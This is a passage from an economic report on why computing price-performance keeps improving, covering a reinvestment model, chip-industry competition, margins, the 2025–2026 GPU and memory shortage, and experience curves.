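*Innovation gets (mostly) harder* replies to this kind of objection. Economists' growth models often do assume that a given amount of research resources produces a fixed amount of progress, as DeLong's baseline implies. But those resources include equipment as well as people, and the equipment improves as technology advances. A chip designer today works with much faster computers than one in 1971. Under fairly standard assumptions, better equipment would let the same number of researchers sustain the same percentage growth, but that prediction is inconsistent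 with the data.

The newsletter also argues that people care about percentage growth because they have come to expect it. This answer is more useful here because the price-performance trend is one of percentage growth. Bloom and colleagues say that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" might have been a more accurate title for their paper.

DeLong's baseline is also much too pessimistic for chips. If each researcher had added a fixed number of transistors to a chip per year, 35% growth would have required about three million times as many researchers by 2014. The industry needed only 18 times as many, so progress got harder far more slowly than it would have if new ideas had merely added to the old ones.

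### A simple model of the loop

The following model is this report's own illustration, not a published result. It shows what the loop needs in order to produce steady growth. Let A be price-performance, g its logarithmic growth rate and R research spending, measured by the number of researchers it could hire. Then

g = θR^λ A^(−β)

The constant θ sets how productive research is at the start. The exponent λ measures how much faster progress becomes when research spending rises. If λ is 1, doubling spending doubles the growth rate. If λ is less than 1, some of the extra work is wasted, for example because researchers duplicate each other's results. The exponent β measures how quickly progress gets harder as the technology improves.

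Economists apply the same form to the whole economy, as in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), and to software, as in *GATE* (2025), a model of the economic effects of AI automation.

For g to stay constant, the benefit of more research must exactly offset the growing difficulty:

λ × (growth rate of R) = β × g

Revenue pays for the research. When price-performance grows at rate g, the price of a computation falls at the same rate. The quantity sold grows by εg because of the lower price, and by a further n for other reasons, such as a growing economy or new kinds of software. Revenue is price times quantity, so it grows at

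n + εg − g = n + (ε − 1)g

If firms spend a constant share of revenue on research, R grows at this rate too. Putting it into the condition for steady growth gives

λ × [n + (ε − 1)g] = βg

g = λn / (β − λ(ε − 1))

The formula applies only if the denominator is positive. Bloom and colleagues' results suggest a value for β. With λ = 1, research productivity falls at βg, so β is 6.8% divided by 35%, or about 0.19. This uses transistor counts as a stand-in for price-performance, although the two have often grown at different rates. Suppose also that ε = 1.1 and n = 3.15% a year:

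- denominator = 0.19 − 0.1 = 0.09
- g = 0.0315 / 0.09 = 0.35, or 35% a year
- doubling time = 0.693 / 0.35 = 2.0 years
- growth of research spending = 0.0315 + 0.1 × 0.35 = 0.0665, or about 6.7% a year

Demand that grows by only 3.15% a year independently of price can support a doubling of price-performance every two years. This is possible because lower prices add another 3.5% a year to revenue growth, and each 1% of growth in research spending produces more than 5% growth in price-performance.

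The model doesn't predict the historical rate, because n was chosen to give 35%. With λ = 3/4, Bloom and colleagues' estimate of the fall in research productivity drops from 6.8% to 5.1% a year. But β falls in the same proportion as λ, so the steady growth rate stays the same.

### How sensitive is the growth rate?

The elasticity has a much larger effect. The table keeps β at 0.19 and n at 3.15%:

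| Price elasticity ε | Growth of price-performance | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 11% | 6.4 |
| 1.0 | 17% | 4.2 |
| 1.05 | 22.5% | 3.1 |
| 1.1 | 35% | 2.0 |
| 1.15 | 79% | 0.9 |
| 1.19 or more | No steady rate | – |

Even the small difference between Demirer and colleagues' two elasticity estimates, 1.08 and 1.11, would change the doubling time from 2.4 to 1.8 years. The estimates have standard errors of about 0.2, which are too large to distinguish the two. Nobody knows the elasticity for computing well enough to derive the growth rate from a model like this.

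With an elasticity below 1, the loop can continue only if demand grows faster for other reasons. At 0.8, lower prices reduce revenue, and n would have to be 13.7% a year to sustain 35% growth. New uses and a growing economy would then be driving the trend, despite the revenue lost to cheaper computing.

Reinvestment alone (n = 0) gives steady growth only if the elasticity happens to be exactly 1.19, in which case the model is consistent with any growth rate. If the elasticity is 1.1, revenue grows too slowly to offset the growing difficulty of research. Price-performance keeps improving, but its growth rate halves from 35% in about 32 years and continues to fall towards zero. If the elasticity is 1.3, revenue grows too fast. The price-performance growth rate then doubles in 13 years and becomes infinite after 26, which is impossible in practice.

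Growth can look steady for a long time even when it is not at its steady rate. In the main example, the model takes about 22 years to close half of a small gap between the actual growth rate and the steady one. If price-performance started growing at 20% a year instead of 35%, its growth rate would be only 25% after 20 years. A straight line on a logarithmic chart therefore isn't good evidence that the loop has reached its steady rate.

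### Where the technology comes in

The model explains the trend by both reinvestment and the properties of silicon. The technology determines β, which measures how quickly progress gets harder, while the economy determines how much research firms can afford. Bloom and colleagues found a lower β for chips than for any other case they compared, except one measure of cotton yields on which research became more productive. They estimated β at 3.4 for the US economy as a whole and between 4.5 and 7.2 for corn.

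This helps explain why other industries reinvest without improving as fast. With a β of 3.4 and everything else as in the main example, growth would be only about 1% a year. A high β may also be why growing sales in the prewar calculator industry did little to make computation cheaper.

Research productivity has fallen faster for chips than for the economy as a whole because chips have improved so much, even though each improvement in chips adds less to the difficulty of the next. Bloom and colleagues suggest that demand for better chips, which are useful in almost every industry, grew fast enough to make the extra research worthwhile.

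The slowdown after 2004 could fit the model in two ways. Losing the speed gains from smaller transistors might have been a single setback, equivalent to a drop in θ. Growth would then have fallen at once and recovered over several decades, provided that revenue kept growing. The loss might instead have made every later improvement harder, which would mean a higher β and a permanently lower steady growth rate. CPU price-performance has shown no sign of a recovery, but 20 years is too short to rule one out. The model also leaves out improvements that come from production experience rather than research.

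During the AI boom, revenue has been growing much faster than lower prices alone could explain. At an elasticity of 1.1, the recent growth in AI chips' price-performance would raise spending by only about 4% a year, but Nvidia's revenue rose by 65% in the year to January 2026. Almost all of that increase must have come from new demand, or from a much stronger response to price than Demirer and colleagues found.

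If the whole industry increased its research as fast as TSMC did in 2025, by 21%, the model implies that a 35% growth rate would rise to about 39% within a year. The actual effect would take longer because a new manufacturing process takes years to develop, and a sudden rise in spending probably involves more duplicated work than a gradual one. If price-performance doesn't speed up by the early 2030s despite several years of such spending, either β is higher than it used to be or research spending matters less than the reinvestment explanation requires.

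## Does competition set the pace of improvement?

Competition strongly affects computing prices, but there is much less evidence that it makes computing improve faster. In the most detailed model of the processor industry, removing Intel's only serious rival raises prices by half but barely changes the rate of progress. Having several manufacturers also means that a new generation of chips can arrive on time even if some manufacturers are late.

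The reinvestment explanation works only if competition both makes firms improve their products faster and makes them pass the gains on to buyers. Either can happen without the other. A monopolist could halve its costs every two years without ever cutting its prices, and fierce rivals could cut prices so far that they have no money left for research.

### Races between a few manufacturers

*From Moore's Law to Market Rivalry* argues that competition is unusually strong even though only a handful of companies can make the most advanced chips. The paper is from the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a policy institute, and is partly a case against antitrust action in the chip industry.

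Its argument is that chip manufacturers don't mainly compete by undercutting each other on the same product. They race to win most of the orders for each new node:

1. A manufacturer commits tens of billions of dollars three or four years before it knows whether the process will work or who will buy the chips.
2. The winner attracts the largest customers, who design their chips around its process and can't easily move.
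3. Its profits help to pay for the next node, where the race starts again and a rival can overtake it.

On this view, a high market share or profit margin is weak evidence of how hard a company must work to keep it. Intel, the main example, led the industry for decades, but at its 10 nm node it tried to avoid extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, a new and expensive way of printing very fine patterns. TSMC and Samsung adopted EUV, and by 2020 Intel had lost its lead.

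A chipmaker can risk billions of dollars on one customer's order. In 2010 Apple asked TSMC to make the processors for its phones, and TSMC agreed to take half the order. According to an Apple executive quoted by ICLE, TSMC borrowed $7 billion, invested $9 billion and had 6,000 people working around the clock to bring a factory into production in 11 months. Apple later gave TSMC all of the work, including Samsung's share.

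These cases show that leaders can lose their lead, but not that the fear of losing it makes them improve faster. Intel had strong reasons to get its 10 nm process right but failed to do so. It has also become harder for companies that drop out to return. GlobalFoundries, an American foundry, stopped developing its most advanced process in 2018, and Intel has warned that it may cancel a future process unless it finds a major customer. ICLE's evidence that customers can switch includes Huawei's move from TSMC to the Chinese foundry SMIC, but Huawei moved because US export controls had cut it off from TSMC.

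According to the paper, research and capital spending by American chip companies stayed at around 30% of their revenue from 2001 to 2024, even though many manufacturers stopped competing at the leading edge in those years. Having fewer rivals evidently didn't lead the industry to reinvest less. That could be because the remaining rivals were enough of a threat to keep companies reinvesting, as ICLE would argue, or because competition was never the main reason for reinvesting.

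### How rivals kept memory chips on schedule

The memory industry offers better evidence that rivalry affects timing. In the late 1970s, American companies led the market for 16K DRAM chips. They tried to get ahead in the next generation, 64K chips, by using techniques meant for the generation after that, and almost all of them ran into problems. Japanese manufacturers instead improved their 16K designs and brought 64K chips to market almost two years earlier. By 1983 they had three-quarters of the world's DRAM sales.

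If American companies had been the only ones making these chips, the whole generation would probably have arrived about two years late. Instead, the American companies lost their customers because of their delay. Manufacturers in different countries had chosen different technical approaches, so they were unlikely to all fail at once.

The same episode shows that competition can discourage companies from attempting large improvements. A chip maker's costs fall quickly as its output grows, so the first company to sell in volume can undercut those that arrive later. A company therefore loses money when its product is late, whether it fell behind schedule or chose to delay the product to make it much better. This favours a regular pace over the fastest possible one, which may partly explain why progress in memory chips was so steady.

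Cooperation and government subsidy, as well as reinvestment, helped make the Japanese companies competitive. From 1976 to 1979, five of them ran a joint research programme, and the government paid about $250 million, or 40% of the cost.

### Competition between platforms

Computer makers have competed differently from chip makers. For much of the industry's history, customers chose a platform, a family of compatible hardware and software such as IBM's mainframes, and stayed with it because replacing their programs was expensive. Rivals rarely beat an established platform by competing with it directly. New platforms instead started with customers the old one served badly, then improved until they could take over some of its work. Personal computers, for example, began as machines for individuals, and networks of small computers later took over jobs that companies had run on mainframes.

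Competition also increased within platforms. IBM had controlled every important part of its mainframes, but different companies led in processors, operating systems and programs for personal computers. A challenger could therefore compete in one part without replacing the rest.

The timing gives some support to the idea that this competition sped up progress. Nordhaus's doubling time for price-performance fell from 3.2 years in 1975–1985 to 0.9 years in 1985–1995, when small computers were challenging larger ones. However, price-performance also doubled every 1.6 years in 1955–1965, when IBM came to dominate the industry. The faster growth after 1985 could also be due to better chips, or cheap home computers could have made the previous decade look slow.

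Bresnahan, Greenstein and Henderson (2012), in *Schumpeterian Competition and Diseconomies of Scope*, point out that firms that dominate one technological era often fail to dominate the next, even though the threat from a new platform should push them to innovate. Their examples are IBM and Microsoft. Nvidia's rise fits the same pattern. It sold graphics chips for games, a market that Intel's CPUs served badly, and those chips later took over much of the world's heaviest computing, although Intel had the money and the incentive to respond. In this case, competition kept price-performance growing by letting buyers move to a different technology, and did little to speed up improvement in the old one.

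### Intel without AMD

Ideally, researchers would test whether a rival makes a firm improve faster by comparing the same industry with and without that rival. Goettler and Gordon (2011) made this comparison in *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?*, using a model of the PC processor market. From 1993 to 2004, Intel and AMD made 95% of these chips, and processor performance doubled about every 21 months.

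In the model, each company decides every three months how much to charge and how much to spend on research. Spending more on research raises the chance that the company's best chip moves up one step in quality. Each step is easier for a company that is behind, since it can learn from the leader. Buyers decide whether to replace their processor or wait for a better or cheaper one. Goettler and Gordon chose the model's parameters so that its prices, market shares and rates of improvement matched the real data, then removed AMD and calculated what Intel would have done.

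In the scenario without AMD, processors improved 4.2% *faster*. The table gives each scenario's innovation rate, roughly the number of quality steps per quarter. The doubling times are scaled from the industry's actual 21 months.

| Scenario | Innovation rate | Doubling time of performance (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Intel against an identical copy of itself | 0.501 | 25 |
| Intel and AMD | 0.599 | 21 |
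| Intel alone | 0.624 | 20 |
| A planner maximising the total benefit to buyers and firms | 0.869 | 14 |

A monopolist in this market has good reason to keep innovating because its chips don't wear out. In 2004, 82% of PC purchases were replacements, so Intel's toughest competition was often the Intel chip a customer already owned. To sell another one, Intel had to offer something clearly better. Without AMD, it could also have charged more for the improvement, which would have made research more profitable. In the model, progress is slowest when two equally strong companies compete, because competition takes away much of that profit.

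Buyers were still worse off without AMD because prices were 50% higher, which outweighed the faster progress and cost consumers about $12 billion a year. A 50% price rise cuts the performance a dollar buys by a third. If performance then grows 4.2% faster, price-performance takes about 24 years to catch up with its level under competition. On a logarithmic chart, removing AMD lowers the line a lot and makes it very slightly steeper.

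In the model, Intel as a monopolist spent about $1.7 billion a quarter on research, twice as much as Intel and AMD together when they competed, but progress was only 4.2% faster. Part of the reason is that a monopolist has no rival to learn from. Even so, the result suggests that suddenly doubling research spending can have a small effect, much smaller than in a reinvestment loop where doubling research doubles growth.

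The effect of competition on progress depends on the market. Goettler and Gordon found that competition speeds up progress when buyers care a lot about quality and little about price, and that a monopolist innovates less when many customers are buying for the first time. More competition didn't always speed up progress in their model of Intel and AMD. Progress was fastest, at 4.8% above the actual rate, when AMD could sell to only half of the market.

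Competition may speed up progress in AI chips, because many buyers are adding capacity instead of replacing old chips and will pay a great deal for better ones. Nobody has estimated a similar model for AI chips, so the size of the effect is unknown.

Later events in the CPU market provide a rough check on the model. AMD fell well behind Intel after the mid-2000s and then recovered, starting with a new processor design in 2017. CPU price-performance continued to grow slowly after that, even for AMD's own server processors, whereas it should have sped up if competition set the pace. AMD's return probably helped buyers, but it didn't bring back the growth rates of the 1990s.

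Today's AI hardware industry is even more concentrated. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of EUV machines, the newest of which cost more than $400 million each. TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips, and Nvidia receives most of the money spent on AI chips. Yet the price-performance of AI chips has recently doubled about every 1.7 years. Rapid progress doesn't require many competitors at each stage of production, though it may still depend on the possibility of new competitors. Google and Amazon, two of Nvidia's largest potential customers, already design their own AI chips.

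### The roadmap and the self-fulfilling prophecy

A rival explanation is that companies improve at a certain pace because everyone expects them to. On this view, Moore's law is a self-fulfilling prophecy, because chip makers believed the next node would arrive in two or three years and planned for that date.

Expectations matter because no company can produce a new node alone. Each node needs new printing machines, chemicals, measuring equipment and design software, which come from different suppliers and take years to develop. If every supplier expects the next node in three years, a supplier that is ready after two gains little, because the others' products aren't ready yet, while one that takes four loses orders. If they all expect it in two years, two years becomes the sensible target, as long as it is technically possible.

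From the early 1990s until 2016, chip makers and their suppliers set out these expectations in a published roadmap, at first for the United States and later for the whole world. It listed what each future node would need and when, and identified problems that nobody yet knew how to solve. Suppliers could see which research would be useful and by what date. Flamm attributes the faster arrival of new nodes in the 1990s partly to this kind of coordination.

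Competition reinforces shared expectations about when the next improvement is due, because companies that miss the date lose sales to rivals. Japanese companies won the market for 64K memory chips because their chips were ready when buyers expected them, while American companies lost because they aimed for something more advanced.

However, the prophecy does not explain the whole trend well, because the prediction kept changing to fit events. When Moore halved his forecast growth rate in 1975, he expected a new kind of memory chip, the charge-coupled device (CCD), to leave designers almost no wasted space to remove. CCD memories failed because natural background radiation interfered with them, and growth slowed at once, several years earlier than he had expected.

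By the early 1980s, people were applying Moore's law mainly to the density of DRAM chips, which doubled about every 26 months. Later they also applied it to processor speed, and the popular version became a doubling every 18 months. The forecast can't have set the pace if people adjusted it after the pace changed.

The early charts also made progress look smoother than it was. Moore's 1975 chart showed no chips from 1965 to 1968 because he was plotting the most complex chips that manufacturers could make, and the products of those years fell well short of that limit. In 1977, Robert Noyce, who had founded Intel with Moore, used the same chart in two widely read articles without making this clear, so readers could easily take it for a history of chips in general.

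Moore also ran Fairchild's research, and the last point on his 1965 chart was a chip that the company was still developing. His forecast partly described work he could influence, so its early success is weak evidence that it influenced anyone else. He later recalled that he didn't think anyone was planning their business around the 1975 version.

The idea that Moore's law was a self-fulfilling prophecy is more believable from the 1980s onwards. By then, the law's definition for memory chips had settled, international competition made delays costly, and companies were treating the pace as a target. But computing price-performance was already doubling every 1.5 years from 1945 to 1955, before Moore's law was proposed.

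The industry has also fallen short of its expectations when the engineering was too hard or the cost too high. Chip makers planned to move to 450 mm wafers and never did, and Intel's 10 nm process arrived years later than planned. Shared expectations can help decide which date the industry meets, but only among dates that are achievable.

### When prices and costs part

Even if chips get cheaper to make, buyers benefit only if prices follow. The link between the two is the gross margin, the share of revenue left after paying for production:

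price = production cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)

A seller's profit margin affects the growth rate of price-performance only when the margin changes. At a margin of 50%, the price is twice the production cost, and at 75% it is four times the cost. If the margin stays the same, price and cost fall at the same rate, so even a very profitable monopolist can pass on the full rate of improvement.

Suppose that production costs for a given amount of computing halve every two years, while the manufacturer's margin rises from 50% to 75% over a decade. Costs fall 32-fold over that decade, but prices fall only 16-fold, so price-performance for buyers doubles every 2.5 years instead of every two.

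Nvidia's margins are high but have changed little over the past year. The figures for completed quarters come from Nvidia, and the forecast is from secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

| Quarter ending | Gross margin | Price ÷ production cost |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 73.4% | 3.8 |
| October 2026 | 74.8% | 4.0 |
| January 2027 (forecast) | 71–72% | About 3.5 |

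The rise in Nvidia's margin to 74.8% made its prices about 6% higher relative to its costs, a small change compared with the recent 49% yearly growth in AI chips' performance per dollar. The lower margin forecast for January doesn't necessarily mean that customers will get a better deal, because margins also fall when components become more expensive and the seller absorbs part of the increase.

If strong competition cut Nvidia's margin to 50%, its prices would halve, giving customers about as much as 1.7 years of progress at the recent rate. This gain would come only once, and the growth rate would then depend on costs again. Similarly, in Goettler and Gordon's model, competition from AMD makes computing much cheaper without making it improve faster.

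### The shortage of 2025 and 2026

During a shortage, prices can move far from costs. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that the hourly price of a one-year H100 rental rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, bases its price index on a monthly survey of more than 100 buyers and sellers. The firm has a commercial interest in this market because it also helps customers find GPUs to rent, but it checks the survey against actual transactions.

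A dollar of rent bought 28% less computing on an H100 in March than in October, although the chip had not changed. At the recent rate of improvement in AI chips, it takes nearly ten months to gain that much. Some customers were renewing contracts at the price they had agreed two or three years before, so they got no improvement over a period in which price-performance normally at least doubles.

Memory prices moved even further. In early 2026, SemiAnalysis estimated that contract prices for two common kinds of DRAM were on track to reach four and five times their level of a year earlier. Memory prices fell by about 30% a year in the late twentieth century, and at that rate, reversing such a rise would take about four years. Production costs can't have risen nearly as much in a single year, so most of the increase must have gone to memory makers as profit.

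The memory shortage then made the GPU shortage worse. Companies that assemble AI servers raised their prices by considerably more than the cost of their components had risen. Some cloud providers responded by delaying or abandoning new data centres, which left fewer GPUs to rent just as demand was growing. By March, customers had booked all the capacity due to open before August or September.

During the GPU shortage of 2023 and 2024, server makers also widened their margins, and AI customers saw little improvement in performance per dollar until Nvidia's Blackwell chips arrived. The H100's rental price was still low in October 2025, and buyers eventually got the gains that the shortage had delayed.

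SemiAnalysis thought that server makers might not be able to widen their margins as much this time, because the market had matured. That is hard to reconcile with its report that they were already raising prices by far more than their costs had risen. The newer shortage also involves memory, which every AI chip needs, so a new generation of GPUs may not end it as quickly as Blackwell ended the last one.

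### Does scarcity break the loop or fund it?

A shortage raises the price of computing, which interrupts the reinvestment loop at the point where lower prices are supposed to create demand. It also gives producers more money to invest, which could strengthen the loop, depending on who receives the money and what they do with it.

ICLE argues that chip makers typically reinvest high profits in the next round of competition. This describes TSMC fairly well, since it spends about a third of its revenue on factories and equipment, but not Nvidia, which still returns far more money to shareholders than it spends on research. In the quarter to October 2026, Nvidia's revenue was $58.8 billion higher than a year earlier, while its operating expenses, which include research, rose by only $3.4 billion, or about 6% of the extra revenue.

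Nvidia also supports investment by promising to buy from its suppliers. According to secwatch.observer, its supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion. These commitments make it safer for suppliers to build factories, because they know someone will buy the output. They can also make a shortage worse in the short run, since they leave less for other buyers.

Other companies' profits contribute less directly to better chips. A cloud provider that earns more from its H100s can buy more GPUs, but that raises demand before it raises anyone's research budget. A server maker may spend none of its extra profit on chip research. Memory makers can most directly use high prices to expand supply, though a new factory takes years to build. Funding doesn't guarantee success either. ICLE cites about a dozen Chinese chip projects that spent an estimated $50 billion to $100 billion and never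 earned any revenue.

High rents also keep older chips in use longer. This helps buyers during a shortage, but the average chip in service then improves more slowly than the newest one on sale.

The shortage hasn't stopped investment so far. TSMC has raised its spending plans, Nvidia has ordered more, and demand has been strong enough to support both despite higher prices. New demand for AI is driving the loop, rather than the falling prices that are supposed to drive it. Computing should become cheaper than it was in October 2025 once the new factories open, if the extra investment works. But if demand keeps growing faster than supply, the cost of producing a computation could keep falling for years while buyers see little of the benefit.

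## Could learning from production or the nature of computing explain the trend instead?

Learning from production could have driven the growth of price-performance, but production has grown so steadily that the data can hardly separate its effect from a trend over time. The nature of computing better explains why chips have improved several times faster than solar panels or batteries. A computation doesn't need parts of any particular size, so engineers could keep shrinking the parts.

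### The experience curve

In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright described how aeroplanes became cheaper to build as manufacturers made more of them. The pattern now called Wright's law, or the experience curve, is that unit cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles:

cost = a × Q^(−w)

Here Q is the total number of units ever made, a is the cost of the first one, and w measures how steep the curve is. Doubling Q multiplies the cost by 2^(−w). Early studies suggested that cost falls by about 20% per doubling, which means w is about 0.32. At that rate, if the 1,000th aircraft cost $100,000, the 2,000th would cost $80,000 and the 4,000th $64,000. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, think 20% became the usual figure because the early examples were not typical.

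Wright's explanation was that workers get to know the job, waste less material and acquire better tools. According to *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016), he considered only better ways of making a fixed design. Chip makers improve in this way too, for example by scrapping fewer chips from each wafer. But much of the growth in computing price-performance has come from new designs and new manufacturing processes. In an experience curve for computing, cumulative production therefore has to serve as a rough measure of everything the industry has learned, including from research.

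### How learning can look like a trend in time

Devendra Sahal showed in 1979 that an experience curve can produce steady exponential progress. Suppose that cumulative production grows at a constant logarithmic rate r:

Q = Q₀ × e^(rt)

Putting this into Wright's law gives

cost = a × Q₀^(−w) × e^(−wrt)

Everything before the exponential is constant, so cost falls exponentially at the rate wr. If profit margins stay the same, price-performance grows at g = wr. Plotted against time on a logarithmic scale, price-performance is a straight line, even though only production drives its growth.

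Transistors make a good worked case. From 38 years of data, Lafond and colleagues estimated that w was 0.849 and r was 0.582:

- fall in cost per doubling of production = 1 − 2^(−0.849), or about 44%
- time for cumulative production to double = 0.693 / 0.582, or about 1.2 years
- predicted rate of cost decline = 0.849 × 0.582 = 0.494
- time for cost to halve = 0.693 / 0.494, or about 1.4 years

Measured directly from the costs, the rate of decline was 0.498, almost the same.

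If cost falls at rate g for any reason while cumulative production grows at rate r, the data will fit an experience curve with w = g / r. The match is therefore not evidence that production made transistors cheaper.

Falling prices could even produce an experience curve by themselves. If research alone cut the cost of transistors at a rate of 0.498 a year, and the price elasticity of demand were 1.17, sales would grow at 1.17 × 0.498 = 0.583 a year. The data would then show an experience curve with w = 0.85, even though nobody had learned anything from production. That elasticity is only slightly higher than the ones Demirer and colleagues estimated for AI services.

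### Testing the two laws

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested six formulas on 62 technologies, with 10 to 39 years of data for each. The formulas included Wright's law and a simple exponential fall in cost over time. They call the exponential formula Moore's law, although it applies to any product and doesn't involve transistor counts.

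They used hindcasting, which means forecasting from a date in the past. For each technology, they fitted a formula to the data up to a given year, forecast later costs and compared the forecasts with the actual costs. They repeated this for every possible starting year.

Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but the time trend was close behind, and the difference between them at long horizons was only borderline statistically significant. A formula based on yearly output, which represents economies of scale, did slightly worse at short horizons. So the tests can't rule out that large factories, rather than accumulated experience, account for much of the improvement. Technologies with shrinking output would have separated the two effects, since experience keeps growing when output falls, but the database contained few of them.

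Nordhaus proposed a formula that combines learning from production with a time trend. It fitted past costs well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison. When production and time rise together, a statistical fit can attribute the fall in costs to them in many different proportions, and the wrong proportions cause little error until the two stop rising together.

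Lafond and colleagues later ran a similar test on 51 technologies. They supplied the experience curve with actual future production, which a real forecaster wouldn't know. Even with this large advantage, it only slightly outperformed the time trend.

The reason is that cumulative production is a running total, which smooths out booms and slumps. Suppose that a product's yearly output has grown by 50% for a long time and should reach 100 units this year. Past output then adds up to 200 units, and this year's output would raise the total by 50%. If a recession cuts output to 70 units, the total still rises by 35%. Lafond and colleagues derived a general rule for production that grows at an average logarithmic rate q:

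variance of growth in cumulative production ≈ variance of growth in yearly production × tanh(q / 2)

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is always below 1, so cumulative production fluctuates less than output does. For DRAM, where q was 0.626, yearly growth in output had a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. The rule gives about 14 for cumulative production, and the measured figure was 13. Cumulative DRAM production grew by an average of 63% a year, so with variation of this size it still looks much like a smooth exponential.

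The method may also have made some series look smoother than they were. Records rarely go back to the first unit, so Lafond and colleagues estimated earlier production by assuming it had grown at the same average rate as later production.

### Does production cause the improvement?

A convincing test needs production to change for reasons unrelated to cost. Lafond and Farmer, with the economic historian Diana Greenwald, found such a case in American manufacturing during the Second World War. Military needs largely determined how much the government ordered, so falling costs weren't the main reason for growing output. Production also changed less steadily than in peacetime, which made its effect easier to separate from a time trend. They attributed about half of the fall in costs to growing experience and the rest to a trend over time.

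This is good evidence that production can lower costs, but it is less clear that the same split applies to computing. Wartime factories made many copies of standard designs, which is where learning on the factory floor should matter most, while chip makers replace their designs and processes every few years.

Other research shows that technologies can improve rapidly without production. Jeffrey Funk and Christopher Magee studied 13 technologies that got much better before anyone sold them. They traced the gains to new materials, new processes and smaller features, all of which came from deliberate research. Chip makers also made most of their progress by shrinking features, so at least one of the main sources of improvement in computing doesn't depend on high-volume production. Magee's group also found, in a study cited by Lafond and colleagues, that costs kept falling exponentially in fields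 where experience did not grow exponentially. However, that study measured experience by yearly patents, which reflect research more than production.

Prewar calculators are a problem for the experience curve. Output rose more than 100-fold between the 1890s and the 1910s, so cumulative production must have doubled nearly seven times. If each doubling cut costs by 20%, the cost of making a calculator should have fallen by more than three quarters. Perhaps it did, but computation hardly got cheaper, because a cheaper machine doesn't help much when its operator limits the speed of the work.

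Wright's law doesn't specify which production to count, and for AI chips the choice greatly affects the result. In Epoch AI's sales data, the computing power sold per quarter rose about 40-fold from early 2023 to the end of 2025, or 5.3 doublings, while performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold. If cumulative output grew as fast as quarterly sales, each doubling cut the cost of computing by about 16%, compared with 44% for transistors. But AI chips come from the same factories as many phone and PC chips. The cumulative output of all these chips grew much more slowly, so by that count each doubling would appear to have cut the cost by far more.

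The experience curve may also reflect reinvestment in research. A team led by the economist Gavin Sinclair argued in 2000 that firms with high past sales expect to sell more, which gives them a stronger incentive to spend on research. Cumulative production would then predict lower costs even if all of the improvement came from that research. If production itself lowers costs, a government can speed up progress by buying more of a product, but if production only encourages research, the government could pay for the research directly.

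### Why experience pays off more in some industries

Even if production does cause improvement, its growth can't explain why computing improves so fast. This table converts Lafond and colleagues' estimates:

| Technology | Years for cumulative production to double | Fall in cost per doubling | Years for cost to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard disk drives | 1.1 | 47% | 1.2 |
| Transistors | 1.2 | 44% | 1.4 |
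| DRAM | 1.1 | 38% | 1.6 |
| Laser diodes | 0.8 | 17% | 2.4 |
| Solar panels | 2.2 | 23% | 5.7 |
| Wind turbines | 1.9 | 5% | 18 |
| Beer | 4.7 | 15% | 19 |

Production growth alone doesn't explain why some technologies get cheaper faster than others. Cumulative production of wind turbines doubled slightly faster than that of solar panels, but their cost took three times as long to halve. Laser diode production grew faster than transistor production, yet laser diodes got cheaper more slowly. Transistor costs fell about four times as fast as solar panel prices. On a logarithmic scale, faster production growth accounts for less than half of that gap. The rest comes from transistors' higher w, the exponent that sets how steeply cost falls as cumulative production grows. The experience curve doesn't explain why w is higher for transistors.

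In some industries, w probably doesn't measure learning from production. For milk, where the data track performance instead of cost, cumulative production grew by only 0.7% a year while performance improved by 2%. Taken literally, each doubling of cumulative production would have cut costs by 83%, but a doubling took a century. Dairy farming must have improved mostly for other reasons, and dividing that improvement by very slow production growth makes the curve look implausibly steep.

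Steady exponential improvement is common across industries, but computing improves faster. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) describes each of 53 technologies as following an exponential trend with its own average rate and random shocks that accumulate over time. Nagy and colleagues likewise found that information technologies follow the same kind of curve as beer and offshore gas pipelines. This is consistent with their 2011 finding that progress in information technology sped up over more than a century, because the newer data cover at most 39 years, too short a period for gradual acceleration to be obvious.

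### Parts that can shrink

One explanation for computing's rapid improvement is that a chip contains billions of nearly identical switches. Doubling the number of switches roughly doubles the number of steps the chip can perform at once, and shrinking them makes room for more. Few other products work like this. Engineers have no way to build a car that travels 1,600 miles on a gallon of petrol, about six doublings better than today's best, because the car must still push a full-sized passenger through the air.

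Being made of identical parts is not enough for a technology to improve as fast as computing has. A solar panel is made of identical silicon cells, but a cell half as large catches half as much sunlight. Full sunlight carries about 1,000 watts per square metre, and a good panel already turns more than a fifth of it into electricity, so the output from a given area can't rise even fivefold. Transistor density, by contrast, rose roughly 100,000-fold between 1971 and 2014. A transistor only has to represent a one or a zero, and a small switch does this as well as a large one until leakage and other physical limits interfere.

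Hard disks are evidence for this explanation. They store data in magnetic material rather than silicon transistors, and their cost fell even faster than that of transistors, although the record covers only 19 years. In both technologies, engineers could represent the same information with a smaller piece of material.

Shrinking parts also has to improve the whole computer, and people have to buy it. Growth must therefore continue at three levels:

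- **Chips:** designers must keep finding ways to add and use more parts.
- **Systems:** memory, communication and cooling must keep up, and programs must have enough work to occupy the new parts.
- **Users:** demand must grow enough to pay for each new generation of factories.

Amdahl's law limits the benefit of extra cores, but the second level is a less serious obstacle than the law suggests because, as the computer scientist John Gustafson noticed, people with bigger machines usually tackle bigger problems. Suppose a program spends a tenth of its time on steps that must run one after another, and the extra data add only work that the machine can split up. Then 100 cores can do 0.1 + 0.9 × 100, or about 90 times as much work as one core in the same time. This helps explain why GPUs kept improving after CPUs slowed down. AI developers could keep using larger models and datasets, whereas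 many ordinary programs had no more work for extra cores to do.

The three levels describe the conditions for rapid growth, but they don't predict its rate. Early adoption of a product can grow exponentially if each user persuades others at a constant rate, but that rate could be 10% a year or 100%. The explanation also fits some computing history poorly. Chips had small, identical parts throughout 1975 to 1995, yet price-performance in Nordhaus's data grew more than three times as fast in the second decade as in the first.

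### Design complexity

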